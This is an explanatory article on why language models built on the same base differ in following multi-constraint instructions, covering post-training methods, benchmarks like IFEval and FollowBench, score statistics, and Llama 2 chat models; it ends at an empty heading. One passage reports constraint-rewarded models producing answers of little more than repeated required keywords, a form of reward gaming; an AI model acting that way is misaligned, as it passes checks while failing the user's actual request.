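# Why language models built on the same base model differ in following complex instructions

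## What can differ between models with the same base

A complex instruction is a request to a language model with several conditions, which researchers call constraints. Assistants differ widely in how many of these constraints their answers meet. For example, a user might paste in a news article and ask for a summary of at most 100 words that includes a table of the main figures and never uses the word "crisis". Assistant A might meet all three constraints with 90 words of plain prose and a small table. Assistant B might write a clearer, better organized summary but run to 150 words, give the figures in a sentence instead of a table, and repeat "crisis" from the headline.

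Assistant A and Assistant B can share a base model, which is a network that developers have trained on a very large body of text (pretraining). Everything developers do afterwards to turn it into an assistant is post-training. Several companies publish their base models, so many assistants share one, and comparing those assistants removes a large source of variation, the base model itself. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) trained two base models of similar size on the same examples. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B then solved 31.5 percent of the problems in a mathematics test, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B solved 49.4 percent. When two assistants share a base model, a gap like the one between Assistant A and Assistant B has to come from post-training or from how someone runs the model, for instance from hidden instructions placed before the user's request.

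### Pretraining and the base model

During pretraining, the network predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. The training procedure then adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the correct token slightly more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most of the text comes from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that pages from the web archive Common Crawl make up 85.3 percent of Dolma, a published corpus of three trillion tokens.

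A base model therefore continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation of a question. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. This example comes from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert. Fortune (2022) described the same behavior in GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might well produce more phrases of the same sort. The request for a 100-word summary could just as easily produce three more writing exercises.

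Base models can still do useful work if the prompt makes the right answer the likely continuation, for example by showing a few solved cases first. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) therefore argued that GPT-3 already had the abilities that post-training "unlocks", because post-training used less than 2 percent of the compute and data of pretraining. Türkoğlu's *Large Language Models* (2026) gives the compute figures as 4.9 petaflop/s-days for training on example answers and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pretraining. The argument is weaker for today's models because developers have since increased post-training compute very quickly, above all for reinforcement learning. One can no longer assume that a recent assistant's skill with constraints was already in the base model.

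### What each stage of post-training tells the model

*WildTrace* (2026), a study of how to detect a model's training data, lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning as three usual components of post-training. All three change the same weights, but each uses a different kind of information about an answer to do so.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses instruction data, which are pairs of an instruction and an answer worth copying. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is the one used in pretraining, except that developers compute it on the answer tokens alone:

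$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the instruction followed by those of the answer, $A$ is the set of positions that belong to the answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct token. Every prediction depends on the instruction, but the model gets no training in predicting what users type. At a loss of 2.3, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1, and at 1.8, about 0.165 (*The Craft of Post-Training*, No Starch Press, 2026).

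This formula has no term for the word limit or the forbidden word. SFT trains the model to imitate the answers in the instruction data, whether they keep to their limits or let a 100-word summary run to 130 words. The loss is computed only on those answers, not on what the model would have written on its own.

In preference training, a person or another model compares two or more answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a separate network that scores any answer. The assistant then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly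 on the stored pairs, without a reward model or new answers. It makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the reference.

Either way, the signal applies to the whole answer, so it reflects constraints only as far as the judge paid attention to them. A judge who prefers Assistant B's 150-word summary for its clarity also rewards it for exceeding the length limit. There is some reason to expect this kind of training to favor longer answers. An appendix to the RLHF Book uses the word "chattiness" for the growing length of answers from models trained with RLHF, along with their bulleted lists and heavy formatting.

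The sequence of SFT followed by RLHF goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write and rank answers. They used about 13,000 prompts for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons, and in 71 percent when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably than GPT-3.

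Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name Lambert and colleagues introduced with Tülu 3, replaces the reward model with a program. For the news summary, the program would count the words, look for a table and search for "crisis". In Tülu 3, an answer received a reward of 10 if it passed its check and 0 otherwise. Many developers now run this stage with GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against the others sampled for the same prompt. The reward is exact for what the program checks but doesn't reflect anything else, so a 90-word summary that gets the article wrong can receive the full reward. Someone also has to decide in advance what the user left unspecified, such as whether the words in the table count toward the 100.

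### What developers can change on a fixed base

Instruction data vary in amount and in who or what wrote the answers. InstructGPT used 13,000 prompts, while Tülu 3, a fully documented family of assistants that the Allen Institute for AI built on Llama 3.1, used 939,344. OpenAI's contractors wrote InstructGPT's answers by hand. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues kept existing answers if a person or a leading model had written them, and had GPT-4o write most of the rest. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results soon after ChatGPT appeared, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks.

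The mix of topics in the training data can also differ. Lambert and colleagues report that more than a third of the SFT prompts in Tülu 3 concern mathematics and about 15 percent concern programming. The set written specifically around constraints has 29,980 prompts, or 3 percent of the total. The team made it by giving GPT-4o a short description of a person, such as a machine learning researcher, and one sample constraint, then asking for a new instruction to match. Requests from real users elsewhere in the mix must also contain some constraints, but nobody wrote them for that purpose.

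That 3 percent is a poor guide to how much training on constraints the finished model received. Prompts with added constraints also make up about a fifth of the pool the team assembled for preference training and half of the roughly 30,000 prompts used in RLVR. Two developers could report the same share in their SFT data and still have trained on very different amounts of these prompts overall.

At the preference stage, developers choose how many pairs to collect, who judges them and which models write the competing answers. Tülu 3 mixed answers from its own SFT model with answers from others. In reinforcement learning, developers choose what to reward and when to stop training. Some 8B training runs for Tülu 3 reached 84.8 on IFEval, a test of constraints that a short program can check, but those models tended to do worse on other tests, and the team released a model that scored 82.4. A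 two-point gap between assistants can therefore reflect a developer's deliberate trade-off.

The order of the stages is no longer standard either, as *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) shows. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, each with SFT and then DPO, and used its reward model only to filter answers. Tülu 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR once, in that order. DeepSeek trained two models from one base, using reinforcement learning without SFT for R1-Zero and alternating between SFT and reinforcement learning for R1. In 2026 several developers began to train separate specialist models, for example in mathematics or programming, and to merge their skills into a single model. That model writes its own answers and learns to match the probabilities the relevant specialist would assign to each token. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts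 nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4, but notes that laboratories are far from agreeing on the method.

Models with the same base can differ in details that few readers of their documentation would look for, such as the chat template and the way the training code averages the loss. A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's answer begins. Lambert and colleagues tried five templates on an early version of their data and got average scores between 51.6 and 53.0. They also found that their SFT models lagged behind models trained with other software, and traced most of the gap to how the code averaged the loss. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 50 tokens and one of 500. If the software averages over all 550 tokens, every token has the same weight. If it averages within each answer first and then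 across the two, a token in the short answer weighs ten times as much as one in the long answer, so the same data produce a different model.

### Released models and controlled experiments

Most comparisons of assistants are observational. They run the same test on finished models that share a base and look for what distinguishes the good ones. Lambert and colleagues did this with four models trained by SFT alone on the 8B version of Llama 3.0 or 3.1. The IFEval scores were 34.9 for MAmmoTH2, 42.3 for the older Tülu 2, 52.7 for RLHFlow's model and 72.8 for Tülu 3. This 38-point spread on nearly the same base is strong evidence that SFT greatly affects how well models follow constraints, but only weak evidence about which property of the data matters, because each team chose its own data and changed many things at once.

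Missing information makes differences between models harder to explain. Lambert and colleagues noted that in November 2024 none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking by user votes, had released its post-training data. Barolo notes that a company can publish a model's weights and keep the data private. Models described as sharing a base may also have different starting points. Nvidia trained its Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B from Meta's finished assistant, so the model has Meta's post-training as well as Nvidia's. A comparison with models trained from the raw base would miss that extra training.

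Retraining a model with one factor changed and everything else kept the same comes much closer to identifying a cause. After settling on their SFT data, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8B model without the examples they had generated from descriptions of people. The IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6, while the average over all twelve measures fell only from 60.1 to 58.6. However, this removed several kinds of data at once. The deleted examples made up about 30 percent of the data and included mathematics and Python problems as well as 29,980 prompts with constraints. Removing the mathematics data in a second experiment lowered IFEval only to 70.6, so the constraint prompts are the likeliest explanation for most of the fall. Those prompts were modelled on the 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses, and the effect might have been smaller on types the model had not been trained on.

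Even in a controlled comparison, scores can differ by chance. A number called the seed determines the random parts of SFT, such as the order of the examples. When Lambert and colleagues trained the 70B model three times, changing only the seed, the average scores were 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Five runs of the 8B model stayed within 0.3 points of one another. Scores on a single test can vary more than an average of twelve, but a 19-point drop on IFEval is still far outside either range. A two-point difference between two 70B models, each trained once, could come entirely from the seed.

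## How complex instruction following is measured

Tests of complex instruction following count how many constraints an answer meets. A short program can check some of them, such as a word limit, a forbidden word or a required format, and researchers call these verifiable constraints. Others, such as a formal tone or a fictional persona, need a reader, which in most tests is an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers. Programs and judges make different mistakes, and with either one, two assistants' scores can differ by chance.

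### Constraints that a program can check

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of verifiable constraints, with 541 prompts and 25 types of constraint. The team attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task, used a language model to remove illogical combinations and rephrase the rest, and edited every prompt by hand. One prompt, reproduced in UK Government BEIS's *IFEval*, forbids commas, requires at least three highlighted sections and sets a length in words.

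An exact check can fail an answer that any person would accept. For example, if a user wants an email to end with a particular postscript and the model writes it in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold text break the match. Zhou and colleagues therefore report both a strict score, which tests the answer as written, and a loose score, which tests eight versions of it. One version is the original, and the others remove bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. A constraint counts as met if any version passes. Under the loose score, a harmless opening like "Sure, here it is" doesn't make an answer fail, but some answers that exceed their word limit pass because deleting a line shortens them.

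Zhou and colleagues also count in two ways, by single constraint and by prompt, where an answer passes only if it meets every constraint. Combined with strict and loose checking, this gives IFEval four scores. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9 percent by prompt with strict checking and 85.4 percent by constraint with loose checking, a difference of more than 8 points on the same answers. Developers don't always report the same score. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) reports the average of all four, which readers can't compare with any single score.

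By 2025 IFEval no longer separated good models well. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noted that many leading models scored above 80 percent, including some with only 2 billion parameters. They attributed the high scores to overfitting, because developers had trained their models on the same 25 types of constraint that IFEval uses. Their test, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new types of constraint in seven categories, including counting, ratios and copying. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires every Nth word to be in French. The team added one or two of these constraints to unreleased requests from ChatGPT users, and people checked that each constraint suited its request.

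The 8B version of Tülu 3 scored 82.4 on IFEval but only 28.9 on IFBench. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of the leading models of early 2025, also scored below 50 on IFBench. Overfitting probably explains part of Tülu 3's drop, but the size of the drop is a poor measure of overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so a model that had never seen either set would presumably also do worse on it.

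### Constraints that need a judge

*FollowBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models follow constraints on content, situation, style and format, and whether they can follow a pattern set by examples. The researchers made its 820 instructions by adding one constraint at a time. "Recommend 5 films" becomes a request for five Chinese films at level 1, five Chinese films released before 1990 at level 2, and so on up to level 5. Programs check the answers where a rule is enough, and GPT-4 judges the rest.

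They score a level with two measures. For $m$ instructions with $n$ constraints each, let $c_i$ be the number of constraints that the answer to instruction $i$ meets. The hard satisfaction rate (HSR) and soft satisfaction rate (SSR) are

$$\text{HSR} = \frac{\text{number of answers with } c_i = n}{m}, \qquad \text{SSR} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_m}{m \times n}$$

HSR is therefore the share of fully correct answers, and SSR is the share of single constraints met.

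Suppose Assistants A and B each summarize four articles. Every summary must stay within 100 words, include a table and avoid the word "crisis". A meets all three constraints in three summaries and none in the fourth. B always includes the table and avoids the word, but stays within the limit only once. Both meet 9 of 12 constraints, so both have an SSR of 75 percent, but A has an HSR of 75 percent and B only 25 percent. A is clearly better for a website that rejects any summary over 100 words. An editor who can trim a long text might prefer B, whose mistakes are predictable and easy to fix.

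The third measure, consistent satisfaction levels (CSL), is the average number of levels a model passes in a row, starting from level 1. A model passes a level if its answer there meets every constraint. With $g$ starting instructions, and $L_i$ for the number of levels passed in a row on instruction $i$,

$$\text{CSL} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_g}{g}$$

CSL counts how many levels of an instruction a model passes in a row, starting from level 1. A model that passes levels 1, 2 and 4 but fails level 3 therefore scores 2 for that instruction. GPT-4 averaged 3.3. It often passed a higher level after failing a lower one, but those later passes don't count toward its CSL.

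Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-4's reliability as a judge by comparing its judgments with the majority view of three experts on whether the answers in 100 cases met all their constraints. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 88 percent of cases when its prompt included every step in which the instruction had been built up, and in 79 percent without those steps. When a general prompt asked for a quality score from 0 to 10, and scores above 5 counted as a pass, agreement was only 67 percent. The experts agreed with one another 85 percent of the time. With 100 cases, the difference between 88 and 85 percent is too small to show that GPT-4 judges better than a person, but the gap between 88 and 67 percent is large. A model's rank for general answer quality is therefore weak evidence of its skill with constraints.

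Scores also depend on which model judges the answers. In *COMPLEXIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B grade the same answers from 14 models. The choice of judge changed a model's score by 7.1 points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the models, and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13. All three ranked the models in nearly the same order, so comparing models is reasonably safe if one judge grades them all, but less safe when their scores are close. Pairs of judges agreed on 94 to 96 percent of individual requirements, but each judge passed about 90 percent of requirements, so they would often agree by chance. After correcting for this, the agreement was only moderate.

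Published scores on the same test may be on different scales because papers use different judge models. For example, *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini as the judge for FollowBench, while Jiang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4.

CELLO, a test by He, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Real-World Complex Instructions?*, has no judge, though many of its 523 samples are open-ended. The samples cover nine tasks and often include long, noisy input or several rounds of conversation. Programs score each answer on up to four criteria, with partial credit:

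- **Count limit** covers the number of words, sentences or items. An answer of $n$ words with a maximum of $l$ scores $l/n$ if it is too long, so 150 words against a limit of 100 earns 0.67.
- **Answer format** is the average of two scores: whether software can read the output in the required format, such as JSON, and what share of the format's expected keywords it contains.
- **Task-prescribed phrases** is the share of the phrases demanded by the instruction that appear in the answer.
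- **Input-dependent query** is the share of key phrases from the input text that a correct answer needs, with a penalty for copying the input.

He and colleagues chose partial credit because small models scored so low under all-or-nothing scoring that they were hard to tell apart. With partial credit, however, an average of 0.7 might mean many near misses or a few complete failures. Keyword matching also gives credit to an answer that contains the right phrases but combines them into a false statement.

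### Where recent models stand

Many models now score close to the maximum on IFEval, but several tests from 2026 are much harder. ComplexIF, by Xu and colleagues, has 1,245 conversations, each with four to ten user messages and one to three verifiable constraints from IFBench. The constraints appear at different points in the conversation, and the final answer must meet all of them. The team kept a conversation only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts, so all the tasks were possible, with a few exceptions after a later change to the checking program.

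The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 48.4 percent of these tasks. The average was 25.1 percent, and it fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 20.5 with two and 12.5 with three. Longer conversations were no harder than short ones, and models followed early constraints as often as recent ones, so forgetting is not the main problem. ComplexIF also has 1,471 tasks with requirements such as tone or audience, most of which a judge grades. On those tasks, the models met 90.6 percent of individual requirements, but the share of tasks they passed in full ranged from 53.0 to 76.5 percent. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures are a lower bound on current performance.

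With at most three verifiable constraints per task, ComplexIF cannot trace the decline very far. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with 1 to 12 constraints at a time, drawn from 36 types that programs can check. The average share of single constraints met fell slowly, and a simple formula fits it well:

$$\text{share met with } k \text{ constraints} \approx 72.0\% \times 0.922^{\,k-1}$$

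When given eight constraints, the models met about 41 percent of them, but they met all eight only 5.7 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but even its rate of full success fell below half at seven constraints. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate fell below half at three constraints or fewer.

Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chance of meeting all the constraints is roughly the product of the chances of meeting each one. An assistant that meets each constraint 90 percent of the time will meet eight together about 43 percent of the time, and one that meets each 80 percent of the time will do so about 17 percent of the time. A modest difference in post-training can therefore produce a large gap on long lists of constraints. The same arithmetic does not work on the averages over all 15 models, because a model with a 41 percent chance on every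 constraint would almost never meet eight. The 5.7 percent average presumably comes mostly from the strongest models.

Asking the models to plan before writing did not help. Letting them correct their answers, or keeping the best of five attempts, delayed the collapse by only one or two constraints.

In Vasileva's results, the hard and soft rates also rank two models in opposite orders. Llama 3.1 405B met 46.4 percent of individual constraints and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 42.1 percent, but Gemini met every constraint in 39.4 percent of its answers and Llama in only 12.4 percent. The scoring may explain part of this. The models had to put their answers inside a pair of tags, and Gemini did so only 47 percent of the time. When the tags were missing, the program scored the entire response, including any working notes, and such a response could easily fail several constraints at once.

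In many professional tasks, the constraints also depend on the content, for instance when a table has to hold the results of an analysis. *CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 64 such instructions, each with two to six constraints. Eight models, most of them from 2025, met between 63 and 78 percent of the individual constraints, but none gave a fully correct answer to more than 16.6 percent of the instructions. On 40 tasks based on logs from a medical service, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest hard rate, at 41.5 percent. Another 70 tasks require a model to carry out a procedure with software tools, such as booking a flight, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 70 percent of these correctly.

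### How to compare two assistants fairly

Before comparing two assistants, researchers need to confirm that both started from the same weights. A shared name doesn't establish this. Nvidia, for example, trained a Nemotron model from Meta's finished assistant rather than from the base model. Some developers also continue pretraining before they begin post-training. A study by He and colleagues separately grouped models whose developers had taken a mainly English base and trained it further on Chinese text. That extra text could explain a gap between one of these models and an ordinary assistant on the same base.

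Each assistant should run with its own chat template, because a shared template would put one of them in an unfamiliar format. Pyatkin and colleagues used each assistant's own template, and reported no starting scores for raw base models because those models have no chat template. Any hidden instructions before the user's message should be the same for both assistants, or absent.

Scores also depend on the settings used to generate text. The temperature controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one, and at 0 it always picks the most probable. Jiang and colleagues varied the temperature for four models, and the FollowBench scores of all four changed, with the best results at moderate values. Many researchers use 0 so that others can reproduce their results. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise,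 because it changes the behavior under study. A test at 0 measures slightly different behavior from what people will see if they use the assistant at its default temperature.

Reasoning, the text that some models write for themselves before they answer, has a larger effect. Xu and colleagues raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 percent by turning reasoning on, while going from the 4B to the 27B version without reasoning added only about 7 points. Reasoning also lengthened responses from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. In their main comparison, the proprietary models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models ran with it off, so the gap between the two groups is partly due to this setting. A fair test uses the same reasoning setting for both models and allows enough tokens for them to finish.

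A comparison of two assistants must also use the same scoring method, including the same choice among IFEval's four scores and the same judge model. At least one test should contain types of constraint that neither assistant was trained on. IFBench is a good candidate for older models, but it has been public since 2025, and developers may have trained newer models on similar constraints. Outsiders cannot be sure that a constraint is new to a model without access to its training data.

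Finally, evaluators need to check the quality of the answers as well as whether they meet the constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rate how well answers met the request without its constraints. Models they had trained with rewards for meeting constraints met more of them than before, but GPT-4.1 rated their answers lower. In one extreme case, the answer to a pricing problem was little more than the required keywords repeated over and over.

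### How large a gap has to be

A test contains only a small sample of the requests that people could make, and another equally good set of prompts would give a slightly different score. If a model passes a share $p$ of $n$ prompts, the standard error of the score and its 95 percent interval are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad p \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

A score of 80 percent on IFEval's 541 prompts has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95 percent margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. For a score of 30 percent on IFBench's 300 prompts, the margin is about 5.2 points. For the best model on the 64 instructions in CCR-Bench, the margin is about 9 points, so the order of the top few models there could easily be chance.

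These formulas treat the prompts as independent, but constraints within one prompt are not independent, because a single long answer can break several of them. A score calculated per constraint therefore needs a correction that treats each prompt as a cluster. On one reading test, where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, accounts for this by resampling whole clusters.

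The margin for a difference between two assistants is larger than for either score, because both scores are uncertain. Near 80 percent on IFEval, it is about 4.8 points if one treats the two results as separate samples. That wastes information, since both assistants answered the same prompts and tend to find the same ones difficult. A paired test looks at the difference prompt by prompt. Suppose Assistant A passes 433 of the 541 prompts and Assistant B passes 411, as follows:

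| | Assistant B passes | Assistant B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant A passes** | 391 | 42 |
| **Assistant A fails** | 20 | 88 |

The scores are 80.0 and 76.0 percent, a gap of 4.1 points before rounding. As separate samples, the margin is 4.9 points, and the gap could be chance. In the paired test, the 479 prompts with the same result for both assistants contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty. The standard error is

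$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{541}\left(\frac{42+20}{541} - \left(\frac{42-20}{541}\right)^2\right)} \approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The margin of error is now 2.8 points, so the interval for the gap runs from about 1.2 to 6.9. The scores haven't changed, but the evidence for a real difference is much stronger. This is a good reason to publish results for each prompt, because nobody can run the paired test from two averages.

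*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives a rule of thumb for readers who have only average scores. It is based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most tests, the standard error of the paired difference between two models is about the same as the standard error of one model's score. By this rule, the difference between two models has to exceed roughly 3.4 points to be statistically significant when they score near 80 percent on IFEval, and roughly 5.2 points when they score near 30 percent on IFBench.

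Wang also distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to a model giving different answers to the same question. In paired comparisons the second was usually larger, and averaging the scores of several answers to each prompt can reduce it. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, two models scoring near 50 percent must differ by about 11 points to be told apart without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging. The gain can be greater for two models trained from the same checkpoint, because they tend to resemble each other more.

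Comparing many assistants at once can also produce false positives. Ten assistants form 45 pairs, and even if there were no real differences, about two pairs would still show a significant difference at the 95 percent confidence level. *evalci* has standard corrections for this. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a single test of whether any of several models differ, which reduces to the paired test when there are two.

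### Why one training run may not be enough

A paired test can show which of two finished assistants does better, but not whether one developer's training method is better, because training the same model again with a different seed would produce a different assistant. Using more prompts or more answers per prompt does not solve this problem.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training datasets, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. The 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or method they had measured, and about twice the margin of error from sampling questions. Instruction following varied even more. Every prompt asked for a final line in a set format, which the three models omitted in 10, 41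 and 3 percent of their answers. A researcher who had trained only the second model might have wrongly attributed its results to the training data.

Other measurements range from much smaller to about as large. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points on a set of medical criteria for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with three seeds. In *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of how to teach models new facts without losing general behavior, the standard deviation over three runs was between 0.35 and 5.29 points, depending on method and setting. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a similar range across tasks, with standard deviations over five seeds of about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 on another. None of these studies used IFEval or IFBench, so they give only a plausible range for how much constraint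 scores vary between runs.

Some of the apparent variation between training runs is noise in the test. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by how often a model solved them, and models trained with different seeds produced different lists. Testing a single checkpoint twice, with 32 answers per problem each time, reproduced about 81 percent of that disagreement. Averaging several answers per prompt is therefore worthwhile before paying for more training runs.

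Using the same seeds for both methods also pairs their training runs. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B with two reinforcement learning methods, using the same three seeds for each. The new method led by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points, an average of 3.15 with a 95 percent interval from 1.64 to 4.65. Three runs of each method were enough to detect the lead because it was so consistent across seeds. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that, without pairing and with the variation they saw, reliably detecting a 6.3-point effect would take about 11 runs of each method and a 3.2-point effect about 40, both more than they could afford.

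## The chat models built on Llama 2

In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of base models, along with its own assistant, Llama-2-chat. Other groups soon trained assistants from the same base models. That year, He and colleagues tested 34 models on CELLO, their test of long, realistic instructions. The best 7B assistant scored more than twice as high as the worst, which raised the question of what post-training contributes to following complex instructions.

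### Scores that follow neither data volume nor RLHF

The table shows nine of the Llama 2 assistants that He and colleagues tested. They list the number of instruction examples in units of "w", meaning ten thousand. CELLO scores run from 0 to 1.

| Assistant | Size | CELLO score | Instruction examples listed | RLHF | Added Chinese training before SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlagAlpha | 7B | 0.309 | undisclosed | no | pretraining |
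| Linly | 7B | 0.381 | 1,200,000 | no | pretraining, new vocabulary |
| Llama-2-chat | 7B | 0.385 | 100,000 | yes | none |
| LinkSoul | 7B | 0.629 | 10,000,000 | no | pretraining |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 7B | 0.641 | 120,000 | no | none |
| Llama-2-chat | 13B | 0.402 | 100,000 | yes | none |
| OpenBuddy | 13B | 0.670 | 1,000,000 | no | pretraining, new vocabulary |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 13B | 0.699 | 120,000 | no | none |
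| OpenChat V3.2 | 13B | 0.720 | 6,000 | no | none |

Neither the amount of data nor RLHF explains the order of the scores. LinkSoul had about 80 times as many examples as Vicuna and scored about the same, while Linly had ten times as many and scored far lower. Among the three 13B assistants without RLHF, scores fell as the listed amount of data rose. Llama-2-chat, the only assistant with RLHF, scored lowest of the 13B models, but two 7B models without RLHF scored as low or lower.

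Chance could explain the smaller gaps but not the large ones. Even if individual answers varied as widely as the scale allows, the margin of error for a difference between two models would be about 0.07. OpenChat's lead over Vicuna is smaller than that margin, while Vicuna's lead over Llama-2-chat is about four times the margin.

He et al. compared Llama-2-chat 7B, LinkSoul and FlagAlpha, which have the same base model, vocabulary and maximum input length. They concluded that the ability to follow complex instructions is strongly correlated with instruction tuning, their term for the training that turns a base model into an assistant. This is a reasonable first explanation, but LinkSoul and FlagAlpha also had additional pretraining on Chinese text, so the three models did not start instruction tuning from the same weights. Comparing LinkSoul with FlagAlpha is fairer because both had additional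 pretraining, and their scores still differ by 0.32. However, the amount and quality of the Chinese text may also have differed, and FlagAlpha's instruction data are undisclosed.

### How the assistants were trained

The listed amounts of data are less comparable than they look. *OpenChat* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that the 13B model learned from about 70,000 conversations that users had shared on ShareGPT. GPT-4 had written the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 had written the rest. The 6,000 examples in CELLO's table are therefore probably only the GPT-4 conversations. If so, OpenChat is not evidence that 6,000 examples were enough to beat a million.

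OpenChat's training also used the difference in quality between the two sources. Each conversation began with a marker for the model that had written the answers, and the loss gave the two groups different weights:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i w_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, c_i), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if GPT-4 wrote the answer} \\ 0.1 & \text{if GPT-3.5 wrote it} \end{cases}$$

Here $x_i$ is the instruction, $y_i$ the answer and $c_i$ the marker. With these weights, 6,000 GPT-4 conversations count for about as much in total as 64,000 from GPT-3.5, if their lengths are similar. When people use the model, their prompts always carry the GPT-4 marker, which makes answers like GPT-4's more likely. Wang and colleagues derive the method from reinforcement learning, but the training is a weighted form of SFT with no human preference judgements. The "no" in the RLHF column is therefore correct,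 but the column doesn't show that this training used a signal about quality, which Vicuna's training lacked.

Vicuna v1.5 used plain SFT on about 125,000 ShareGPT conversations, according to Wang and colleagues. WizardLM, another SFT model, used instructions that a language model had rewritten to be more complex. A later version of WizardLM uses Llama 2 13B, but the CELLO results are for a version built on the first Llama, so they don't belong in the table.

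Llama-2-chat's training was much more elaborate. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (*Llama 2*, 2023) began with public instruction data, then set aside millions of outside examples in favor of 27,540 better ones written by paid annotators. CELLO's table lists 100,000, and it isn't clear what that number includes. The team also collected more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers and used them to train two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety.

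The team then ran five rounds of RLHF. In the first four, the 70B model generated several answers to each prompt, a reward model selected the best, and the team fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. In the fifth, they added PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The smaller models learned from the 70B model's best answers, so a "yes" under RLHF for the 7B and 13B models also means they imitated a larger model.

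This training did make people and LLM judges prefer Llama-2-chat's answers. Wang and colleagues averaged win rates from three tests of general answer quality, in which a language model compared each assistant's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. Vicuna 13B averaged 54.4 percent and Llama-2-chat 13B 74.4 percent, close to WizardLM's 74.3 and OpenChat's 77.3. But on CELLO, Llama-2-chat is 0.30 points behind Vicuna. Either RLHF improved general quality without improving how well the model handled complex instructions, or something about CELLO put Llama-2-chat at a disadvantage.

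### Chinese prompts and keyword scoring

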